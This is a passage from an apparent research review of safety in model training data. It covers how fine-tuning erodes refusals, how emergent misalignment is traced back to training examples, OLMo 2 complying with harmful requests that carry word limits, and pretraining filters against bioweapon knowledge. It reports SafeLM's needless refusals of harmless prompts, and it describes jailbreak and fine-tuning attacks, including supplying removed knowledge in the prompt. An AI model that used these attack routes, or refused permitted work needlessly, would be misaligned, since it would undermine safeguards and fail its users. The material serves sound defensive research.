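The first words of an answer probably matter most. He and colleagues suggest that list examples shift the start of a response from "I'm sorry, but" to "1. The first step is". A model that begins a dangerous answer this way has already complied, and it tends to continue. This would explain why adding "1." to harmless answers did so much damage, and why a filter based only on "I" and "Sure" can work at all. It would also fit the suggestion that direct answers are riskier than elaborate ones. But the rewriting experiment used only Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and newer models may refuse in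 ways that depend less on the first few words.

### Measuring safety together with capability

Researchers often choose the learning rate, the number of passes over the training data and other settings for these experiments without checking whether the fine-tuned model has learned the intended skill. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should first find the settings that teach the skill best and then measure the safety of the resulting model, because that is the model a developer would deploy.

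How long a model is fine-tuned before its safety is tested can change the conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and saved each model after every one of five passes. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later, while accuracy on the task kept improving. For both 8B models, the final version was about as safe as the original. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have reported a loss of safety that a developer might never see in the finished product. Fraser and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study, had found earlier that harmfulness rose or stayed high with further training, so the pattern is not universal.

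In an experiment by He and colleagues, training on 100 random GSM8K examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 41%, but accuracy on maths problems rose only from 18.4% to 21.0%. Hardly anyone would deploy a model for such a small gain. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model on the full GSM8K training set, its accuracy rose from 45.9% to 68.5%, while its share of harmful answers rose by less than two percentage points.

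A model's measured harmfulness can also rise because it has lost capability. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen models answered even dangerous requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, the judge, labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, and the measured harmfulness of the 4B Qwen model rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend catching such cases by checking perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another language model.

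This affects the evidence for filters too. Reddy and colleagues reported seven capability tests alongside their attacks, so incoherent answers are unlikely to explain their results. Hu and colleagues measured performance on the fine-tuning task, but their attack success rate counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even a single letter. Wang and colleagues reported no capability scores, although they trained for ten passes on sets of 1,000 examples, some with answers of only a few words. One of their Qwen models had an attack success rate of 19% on one set of harmful requests and 76% on another.

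## Tracing a bad behaviour back to the data after training

Developers often notice a fault only after training, when a user reports a strange answer or a new version of the model fails a test that the old one passed. They must then work backwards from the behaviour to the examples that caused it. They can use the faulty outputs they already have as the reference set. To show that a particular group of examples caused the fault, they need to retrain the model without those examples and find that this reduces the behaviour more than removing random examples does.

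Researchers have studied two cases in detail. In the first, called emergent misalignment, training a model on bad advice or insecure code on a narrow subject makes it harmful on other subjects. In the second, the open model OLMo 2 learned to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, although nobody had tampered with its data.

### Finding the bad half of a dataset

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence, their version of the influence function that targets a trait instead of a particular output, on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school maths problems. Each was mixed half and half with good answers of the same kind. One bad medical answer, to a person with diabetes, was that skipping every third dose of insulin might help. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture, and an LLM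 judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers used the highest-scoring answers as references, ranked the training data, removed the top examples and trained again.

Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the trait scores in every setting. For the evil trait on Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The projection difference and the vector filter, which compare activations with a probe, did nearly as well on opinions and medical advice. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples. For sycophancy on Qwen, though, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice.

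Insecure code is a poor test of removal here because training on the full mixture left Qwen with an evil score of only about 1 out of 100 and did not misalign Llama at all. Training Qwen on only the most influential examples was more informative. It raised the score about tenfold, so the ranking had found examples that push the model towards evil.

The vector filter and the projection difference are much faster than Concept Influence. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to calculate the curvature. At those speeds, a million examples would take 16 hours with the vector filter and more than 13 days with Concept Influence.

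Kowal and colleagues also used the English part of OpenAssistant, a real post-training dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Of this data, 2% to 3% is toxic. They trained Qwen2-7B on all of it and, separately, on only the examples each method ranked safest.

| Training data | Evil score | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| All | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5%, vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

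The filtered model learned as much as the unfiltered one and picked up about a sixth of the harm, but the harm was small to begin with, at 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. A random 5% of the data might also have taught the model nearly everything while exposing it to much less toxic text. Toxic messages fall within ordinary harm taxonomies, so a moderation classifier is the obvious baseline, but the researchers compared attribution methods only with each other.

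Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and used each of several methods, including one that reads the text, to remove half the data. The table shows how much of the bad advice each method removed and how often the retrained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| Method | Bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
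|---|---:|---:|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence function | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge found almost all the bad advice, and the misalignment disappeared. EK-FAC removed more bad advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. With 800 answers per model, EK-FAC's result is too close to that of random removal to count as an improvement. A rubric was enough in this case because the bad advice was recognisably reckless, even though the misbehaviour it caused in other subjects was surprising.

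### Insecure code and malicious conversation

Training a model on insecure code can cause harmful behaviour with no obvious connection to code, such as malicious advice about marriage. A developer who saw that advice would not naturally inspect the programming examples, and common harm taxonomies have no category for a database query that an attacker can hijack. Attribution could be valuable here if it traced the advice back to the code.

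Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity can trace a model's misalignment back to its training data, using 6,000 insecure programming examples and 6,000 matched secure ones. They ranked the examples by gradient similarity to each misaligned model's own harmful answers. The ranking separated insecure from secure code with a ROC-AUC of 0.604 for the 32B Qwen model and 0.865 for the 24B Mistral model. If the scores of secure and insecure examples are normally distributed with equal spread, removing the higher-scoring half of the data would remove 57% of the insecure examples with Qwen and 78% with Mistral, compared with 50% by chance.

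The Mistral result suggests a real connection, because the same model scored below chance before it was trained on insecure code. The evidence from Qwen is much weaker, because it already scored 0.552 before that training, and a 14B version never trained on insecure code scored 0.590, almost as high as the misaligned 32B model. Some of Qwen's signal therefore does not come from emergent misalignment.

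The test also leaves out the hardest part of the search, finding the insecure code among other kinds of text, because all 12,000 examples were code. A real fine-tuning set also contains recipes, letters and conversations, which may share more of their style with the harmful answers and so rank above the insecure code. The researchers did not remove the flagged code and retrain, so we do not know whether removing code based on even Mistral's ranking would prevent the misalignment. Once a developer suspects the code, an LLM judge can simply check each example for security flaws.

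### Which bad examples do the most damage

Paulo and colleagues tested whether some examples cause more misalignment than others in datasets made up entirely of bad advice. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples, and an LLM judge rated ten answers to each of 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The model trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

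To build the reference gradient, they weighted each of the model's answers by how far its rating was above or below the average for the same question. Better and worse answers therefore contribute with opposite signs, and features they share, such as being written in English, cancel out. This resembles subtracting similarity to refusals, but it needs no separate set of safe answers. The table shows the results of removing different fifths of the career data.

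| Fifth removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |

Attribution clearly ranked the examples better than WildGuard did, but removing the most influential fifth of the data still left the model badly misaligned. A small amount of remaining data can cause most of the misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% the researchers chose.

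Among the printed examples, one of the most influential answers tells a worker returning after a break to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. Another tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist. The least influential answers are often just mediocre, like one that recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. A well-meaning but careless adviser might recommend the course but would be unlikely to suggest the spy story. This difference fits the theory that bad answers strengthen a malicious character the model already contains.

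Paulo and colleagues had an LLM judge rate the examples for wrongness, potential for harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by EK-FAC. None of the five ratings measures whether the adviser seems to mean well, so a rubric that included this might do better. The researchers have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. Some examples may be less influential partly because they teach the bad advice itself less effectively. A model trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset.

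The ranking also depends on the model. The researchers repeated the test with Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and all became misaligned. For car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for two training runs of the same model. For career and educational advice, some correlations between models were negative. Models from the same family did not reliably agree more than models from different families. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores usually gave weaker results than using Olmo's own scores. A developer who wants the best ranking therefore has to compute it on the model that misbehaved.

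In practice, a developer would first want to know which examples are bad, and WildGuard can identify them almost perfectly. On a dataset that was half good and half bad career advice, its ROC-AUC was 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. When each method removed a fifth of this dataset, the model trained on the data filtered with EK-FAC was slightly less misaligned than the one trained on the data filtered with WildGuard, although about 4% of what EK-FAC removed was good advice. But a developer wouldn't need to stop at a fifth, because WildGuard is accurate enough to remove nearly all the bad advice and almost none of the good.

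### A fault that nobody planted

The OLMo 2 case is more realistic because the fault arose during ordinary development. Goodfire noticed it in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests that ended with an instruction about form, such as a word limit. It refused every time when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of attempts when the request added "no more than 50 words". The version from just before preference training refused the request with or without the word limit. The fault was worse in the larger 32B model.

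The researchers traced the fault with a probe, in the following steps:

1. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added one to three formatting instructions to each.
2. They generated 100 answers to each request, with and without the instructions, from the versions before and after preference training. They kept the 150 requests that produced harmful answers only from the later version and only with the instructions.
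3. For each of these 150 requests, they ran the later version's harmful answer and the earlier version's refusal through the earlier version. They averaged the activations over each answer's tokens and subtracted the average for the refusal from that for the harmful answer.
4. The mean of the 150 differences became the probe.
5. For every training pair, they subtracted the activations of the rejected response from those of the preferred one in the same way.
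6. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

Before using the ranking, the researchers checked that the probe represented the right behaviour. Adding the probe to the activations of the earlier version of the model made it comply with harmful requests that included formatting instructions, but hardly affected its answers to requests without them.

The highest-ranked pairs were recognisably wrong. In one, the prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the response that supplies the poem is preferred over the one that declines. In the lowest-ranked pairs, a refusal is preferred over compliance. The way the dataset was built probably explains the errors. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the answer with the highest grade became the preferred response. A refusal cannot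 meet a word limit or adopt a requested tone, so GPT-4o may have given a higher grade to a harmful answer that did both.

The researchers removed the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs, or about 8%, and repeated the preference training. The share of harmful answers to 120 held-out requests fell by 63%. Scores for maths and following instructions hardly changed, but needless refusals rose slightly. At this size, the probe did better than an LLM judge or a version of LESS adapted to preference data. The other two methods did better than the probe at the smallest size tried, which removed far fewer pairs.

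The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored the toxicity of each response without any information about the fault, and the researchers ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the preferred response was. Adding the formatting instructions to the judge's rubric made no significant difference. The mislabeled pairs involved insults and sexual content, which ordinary taxonomies cover, although no taxonomy listed "complies when given a word limit". A developer who had compared the two responses in every pair before training could have prevented much of the fault without knowing what triggers it.

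Goodfire reports that scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. The procedure above requires 3.2 million answers (8,000 requests, two versions of each request, two versions of the model and 100 attempts), and GPT-5-mini scored every one. The judge's $500 paid for about 756,000 scores, two for each training pair, so scoring 3.2 million answers would cost roughly $2,100 if they were of similar length. LESS needs the same preparation because it used the same 150 requests as references, while the judge needs none. A smaller search would probably have been enough, and the developer can reuse the probe on new data. But for a single investigation of this size, the judge may well have been the cheapest method.

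### Swapping the labels and dropping the source

With preference data, the developer can swap a pair's labels instead of removing the pair. Swapping the labels of the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 78%.

Removing the pairs left 37% of the original behaviour, and swapping their labels left 22%. Simple arithmetic would predict a larger difference. If a pair pushes the model towards compliance by an amount c, removing it takes away c, while swapping its labels replaces c with −c, a change of 2c. The first changes probably brought most of the benefit, leaving less to correct. Swapping also lowered the maths score slightly. Not every high-ranking pair is mislabelled, and swapping some of them would teach the model to prefer a worse answer. Before swapping a pair's labels, a developer could have an LLM judge confirm that the preferred response complies with a harmful request.

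The largest reduction came from dropping every pair that contained a response from any of the four worst models, which cut the behaviour by 84% without a significant loss in maths. To choose these four, the researchers calculated how often each of the 20 models' preferred responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. For this, they used a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 activation differences separately and keeps the best match, instead of comparing it with their average.

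This method probably discards far more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, or 140,000. A fair baseline would be dropping four models at random. The other ranking methods each picked a different set of four, so it isn't clear that these models were the only source of the problem. Still, the result could help developers about to collect new data, since it is easier to stop using a model than to inspect all its answers.

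### Searching without a known fault

All of these methods start from a known behaviour, but Goodfire also tried to discover unwanted behaviours directly. The researchers took ordinary user prompts, calculated how the model's activations differed between the earlier and later versions' answers, and compared these differences with those of the training pairs. They then grouped similar rows and columns of the resulting table into clusters. Some clusters reflected harmless changes, such as longer greetings, but others contained harmful requests that the later version no longer refused. The researchers do not claim that the clusters alone would have revealed the role of the formatting instructions.

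Kowal and colleagues did something similar with a 33-million-parameter model that they had trained to produce hostile text whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. Without using knowledge of the marker, they looked for features that were new in the model's activations after this training, then ranked the training data by its influence on those features. The best version reached an AUPRC of 0.946. This shows that such a search is possible, but the model was so small and its fault so crude that the result doesn't show the method would work on a large model.

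Counting the topics in the training data is a poor way to trace a behaviour to its source. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for new behaviours in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, and compares them with an OLMo model's training data. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the data but corresponded to none of the detected changes, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and corresponded to three.

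### Correcting examples instead of deleting them

Swapping labels works only for preference pairs, but a developer can similarly replace bad answers with good ones in ordinary fine-tuning data. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared this with deletion. Epifano mixed 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice with as many ordinary conversations and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the mixture. The model gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of unrelated questions. Epifano then either deleted a random share of the bad answers or had another language model rewrite them correctly, and trained again with three random seeds.

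| Share of bad answers treated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Even deleting half the bad advice had almost no effect, which helps explain the disappointing removal results for Paulo and colleagues. But deleting a larger share can work. In the financial test, the probe removed 76% of the bad advice, and misalignment fell from 18.7% to 2.7%. Correction helps at a smaller share because it also adds good examples. When Epifano had a tenth of the bad answers reworded without correcting them, misalignment did not fall. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 23.1%, about halfway between the results for deletion alone and correction.

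Epifano also compared ways of choosing which answers to correct. Correcting the 685 answers that an LLM judge rated most harmful reduced misalignment to 22.3%. Correcting the 685 that attribution ranked highest reduced it only to 25.1%, partly because 159 of those were harmless conversations. This was no better than correcting bad answers at random, which reduced it to 24.8%, although the random method had the advantage of starting from a list of known bad answers. The judge cost a few dollars, and attribution took 12 hours on a high-end processor.

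A developer may be able to repair a model without tracing the bad answers. Epifano trained the misaligned model for another 107 steps on correct medical answers, and misalignment fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. Correct answers to medical questions that were not in the original data worked equally well, while the same amount of ordinary chat data reduced misalignment only to 14.9%. The developer still has to know that the problem came from medical advice, and nobody has checked whether the repair survives further training.

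Correcting training examples can also work on a commercial model where removing them fails. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted traits of Gemini, such as doubting the dates of documents from 2026. According to Epifano's summary of the results, dropping the implicated prompts had almost no effect on two of three traits, but keeping the prompts and replacing the answers with another model's removed them. The traits seem to have come from many answers written in the same manner, so the model could still learn them from the answers that remained after some were deleted.

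### Behaviour with no traceable source

Sometimes the fine-tuning data contains no small group of examples that could be removed or corrected to fix a behaviour. Rosser and Lee looked for the sources of seven behaviours in Olmo 3, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% ranked highest as sources of each behaviour, and trained again. Only refusal fell clearly more than it did after random removal.

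Removing data failed even for some behaviours that are easy to recognise in text. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use them less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce its use of bold type either. A model trained only on programming problems unrelated to politics also presented both sides and leaned liberal.

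Refusal was different because the model trained on programming problems learned to refuse only after the researchers added the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. This agrees with the OLMo 2 result, where the unwanted behaviour was also a change in when the model refuses. Both experiments suggest that developers can trace refusal to particular examples more easily than general habits of style. Rosser and Lee used a small sample of the data and trained only a small set of added parameters, so full training might produce habits that are easier to trace.

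Before running attribution, a developer can check whether a behaviour predates fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee cut off the fully trained model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the version from before fine-tuning continue them. For most of the behaviours, the earlier version continued in the same way, so fine-tuning had not taught the behaviour and filtering the fine-tuning data was unlikely to remove it. Filtering can still fail when a behaviour passes this check. Fine-tuning did seem to teach the phrase about valid feelings, but filtering did not remove it. OLMo 2's tendency to obey harmful requests that included a word limit was a better candidate for filtering, since the version from just before preference training had refused them.

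## Filtering a pretraining corpus

Rosser and Lee found that most of the behaviors they studied were already in the model before fine-tuning. To prevent such behaviors, a developer has to filter the pretraining corpus. This filtering can also keep a model from learning dangerous facts, so nobody can extract them later.

### What changes at this scale

Pretraining corpora are thousands of times larger than fine-tuning sets. Reflection began with 245 billion raw web pages for its open-weight model Beam and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). At ten milliseconds per page, a classifier running on one processor would take 31 years to read those. Most filtering at this stage is unrelated to safety. Reflection cut the general English part of its web data from 101 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion by removing near-duplicates and low-quality pages.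 A developer can save computing by running the safety filter after such steps.

A web page has no prompt and response, so a classifier can't look for a refusal. The classifier has to judge a long text that may quote a threat in one paragraph and condemn it in the next.

Attribution needs a model's gradients or activations, but before pretraining, the model to be trained doesn't exist yet. The developer has to use an older model, a small one trained for the purpose, or a checkpoint saved early in the run.

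The retraining test is usually too expensive to run at full size, so researchers test filters on small models. Reflection tried its data changes on models with about 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) before the full run with 23 billion, and found little signal below 0.5 billion. Detecting safety effects may require even larger models. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short comments about values to pretraining documents and measured how often the model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas. With a 1.7B model trained on 100 billion tokens, the method improved on ordinary pretraining by about 2 percentage points, so a developer who ran only this test would probably have dropped the idea. With a 3B model trained on 500 billion tokens, the improvement was 18 points.

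### Removing dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of a pretraining safety filter, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They measured success with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless in themselves but are a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

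Their filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist searches each document for technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the same subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass. This cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents with simple string searches.
2. A small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a cutoff. The researchers had fine-tuned it on 198,184 labeled documents.

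The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors. Without the blocklist, the classifier would have processed about twelve times as many documents, using up to 10% as much compute as training. The actual figure would probably be lower, because long documents are more likely to contain two blocked terms.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9B models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, the last 50 billion of which were selected material. For both filtered models, they used the blocklist alone on the first 500 billion tokens and removed every document it flagged. For the last 50 billion, a "strong" filter again removed everything flagged (9.36% of documents), while a "weak" filter removed only the 4.96% that the classifier also rejected. The classifier therefore cleared 47% of the flagged documents in that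 part of the data. The safety results depend more on the blocklist than the description of the pipeline suggests, and using the classifier to check every flagged document would have kept more harmless documents in the training data.

A test-taker can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's activations on a chosen subject. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

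The main advantage of filtering was that the removed knowledge was hard to put back, because a filtered model has to learn it from scratch, whereas a model with a safeguard added after pretraining still has it. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects, while earlier post-training safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subjects.

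This protection matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune, but an attacker might pay to overcome it. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. Getting the text is harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons data would probably be harder to collect than a harmless substitute.

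Filtering also fails if the prompt supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when a question came with a research abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers also tried mixing false biology into the training data, but this had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

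The experiment favoured the blocklist in one respect, because the blocked terms and the text for the fine-tuning attack came from the same 24,453 documents, and the test questions came from the same project. A developer filtering for a real hazard would not have such a close match. The method also depends on the subject having its own vocabulary. Names of pathogens and laboratory techniques are rare in other writing, but an explanation of how to break into a flat needs only words such as "lock", "door" and "screwdriver", and a blocklist of those words would also flag harmless text, such as hardware shops' websites.

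### Harmful text and text about harm

For most kinds of harm, a filter has to distinguish pages that promote it from pages that discuss it. A local newspaper's report on how burglars got into six flats could share most of its words with a forum post that recommends the same method.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) classifies web pages separately for each of five kinds of harm. A page is "safe" if it is unrelated to the harm, "topical" if it reports or explains it, and "toxic" if it promotes it. In the web corpora studied, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% were topical. A filter that removed both would probably lose more news, history and medical advice than harmful text.

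GPT-4o labeled the pages using a detailed prompt, which was checked against the verdicts of two experts on 491 pages. The prompt had a precision of 87% and a recall of 79% for toxic text, compared with 80% and 51% for Google's Perspective API. Its accuracy depended heavily on the model. With a 32B version of DeepSeek's R1, the same prompt found only 3% of the toxic pages.

GPT-4o is too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers used its labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters that accepts up to 1,024 tokens of input. The table shows its results on toxic pages, measured against GPT-4o's labels.

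| Harm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 92% | 88% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Illegal activities | 77% | 75% |
| Misinformation and other ideological harm | 64% | 57% |
| Hate and violence | 59% | 44% |
| Any toxic text | 88% | 81% |

HarmFormer does well on pornography, which is easy to recognise from its vocabulary, and badly on hate and violence, where the writer's intention matters more. Most of its false alarms were pages that merely report an incident. GPT-4o made the same mistake when it labeled the data, so HarmFormer may have learned it from those labels. Its precision would also be lower on the real web, because the researchers left most of the safe pages out of the test set.

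### An audit of flagged documents

The audit by Minder and colleagues in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* shows how much harmless text a classifier can flag in a real corpus. They used a classifier from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a small text-embedding model trained to predict the grades that a GPT-4 model gave web pages, from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). Scoring a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens took about 579 processor-hours, which would cost about $1,200 at $2 an hour. They treated documents that scored 3 or more as harmful, which was 4.7% of the documents in the pool.

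Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, Claude rated 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign (a score of 0 or 1). The false alarms included domain registration records, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets and source code. No person checked the documents, so Claude may also have made mistakes, but the registration records, at least, were probably not severely harmful.

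The 2.7% figure understates how well the classifier would work as a filter, because documents that deserve a 3 or 4 should also be removed. The other samples help estimate how many flagged documents belonged below the cutoff. Claude lowered the score of 85% of the documents that the classifier had given a 3, so that 85% should not have been flagged.

| Classifier's score | Share of corpus | Below the cutoff on regrading | Wrongly flagged share of corpus |
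|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1.0% | unknown | at least 0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | at least 61% | at least 0.6% |
| Total | 4.7% | at least 62% | at least 2.9% |

At most about 38% of the flagged documents were therefore harmful by Claude's standard. The share was low partly because harmful documents were rare, as in the million-example dataset described at the beginning. The classifier probably flagged more harmless documents because it had been trained on ordinary web pages, and this corpus also contained code and technical records. Reflection had a similar problem with general quality filters. A standard set of rules for cleaning web text would have removed 80% to 88% of the mathematics, code and science that the company wanted to keep.

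The audit does not show how much harmful text the classifier missed, because both samples came from documents it had flagged. Measuring that would require a random sample of unflagged documents. The audit also does not show which groups the false alarms affect, although Stranisci and Hardmeier found that filters can remove mentions of some groups more often than others.

Minder and colleagues kept every flagged document and only added a comment to it, so false alarms did little harm. If a developer deletes flagged documents instead, losing registration records may do no harm, but losing safety data sheets could make the model worse at identifying which chemicals are dangerous to mix.

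### Rewriting instead of deleting

Maini and colleagues kept much of the information in harmful pages by rewriting them. They used Llama 3.1 8B to turn the pages into conversations, lessons, podcasts and other formats that explain the harm, and the resulting dataset has about 100 billion tokens. One original is the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains how racism led to such killings. The printed part of the conversation leaves out the city and the year, so rewriting can lose facts too.

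For pages with a score of 4 or 5, they also generated dialogues in which a user makes a related harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why. They used these dialogues to produce articles that teach the same moral lessons but don't feature a chatbot. Finally, they inserted a special tag into harmful passages during pretraining. The model learns to predict the tag where harmful text is likely. When generating an answer, it can then avoid continuations that make the tag more probable.

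The attack success rate of SafeLM, a 1.7B model, fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, and its scores on standard capability tests did not drop. That result reflects all of its safety measures combined, so filtering or rewriting alone may have contributed only a small part of it. SafeLM also refused too many harmless prompts. In a comparison by Minder and colleagues, it refused 33.2% of them, while their own models of the same size refused 13.6% to 17.2%. When they applied their own fine-tuning to SafeLM's pretrained model, needless refusals fell to 17.3% but attacks succeeded more often, so some of SafeLM's resistance to attacks came from its original fine-tuning.

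Rewriting takes much more compute than classification. Generating 100 billion tokens with an 8B model takes about 16% as much compute as training a 1.7B model on a trillion tokens, not counting the compute for processing the input text. For a 70B model trained on the same number of tokens, the share would be about 0.4%.

Minder and colleagues used an alternative that needs less compute. They left the original text unchanged and inserted a first-person comment, on average 53 tokens long, in which an assistant responds to the text so far according to a written set of values. They did this for the flagged documents and for an equal amount of harmless text, about a tenth of the corpus. The comments added only 0.55% to the training tokens. Their models resisted jailbreaks better than a model trained on the same data without comments and better than one that had not learned from the flagged documents.

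This approach would be a poor choice for the biology data, because adding a comment that condemns a weapon still leaves the recipe in the training data. Rewriting the text could remove the recipe, but only if the rewriter can identify which details are dangerous.

### Whether a model needs some harmful text

The success of *Deep Ignorance* does not extend to every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues report that Maini and colleagues and Li et al. (2025) each pretrained models without toxic and other harmful text, then gave them ordinary safety training. These models were sometimes less resistant to attacks than models that had seen the harmful text. Both teams suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour before it can learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt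 by fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that the difference arises because filtering removes knowledge more effectively than propensities. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them cannot work it out. Insulting people or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special information, so a filtered model can still learn to do either from a few remaining examples or from a prompt that demonstrates it. The filtered model may also be worse at recognising what it should refuse.

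One experiment in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* fits this explanation. A 1.7B model received the harmful documents as input and was trained to produce the comments on them, but not to predict the documents themselves. Most of the comments' benefit disappeared on a test of whether the model followed its written values. Training on the harmful text seems to have helped the model use the comments, although this was a single comparison on a small model.

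Models may also pick up harmful traits from very little text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built probes for traits such as malice at successive stages of pretraining. In Olmo 3, they obtained usable probes after only 0.22% of pretraining, or about 12 billion tokens, and the malice probe was already about as effective as any built later. Adding these early probes to the activations of the finished chat model still changed its behaviour. The researchers did not filter the data, so their results don't show what a cleaner corpus would do. But if a model can represent malice after reading so little ordinary web text, a filter that misses a fifth of toxic pages, as HarmFormer does, is unlikely to stop the model from learning to represent it.

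The evidence favours deleting text that contains specific dangerous knowledge and keeping at least some text that shows bad behaviour. Nobody has established how much to keep. The studies that support keeping such text used models of at most 3 billion parameters, and a larger model might learn to recognise abuse from news reports and novels alone.

### What developers disclose

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering out harmful pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it or what effect it had.

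In its November 2026 account of Beam, Reflection says that it removed pornographic and similar content, removed or redacted personal data, and deleted near-duplicates partly so that the model would memorise less. The company gives no amounts or error rates for these safety filters, although it reports detailed figures for the filters that select high-quality text. It leaves detection aimed at individual harms for future models.

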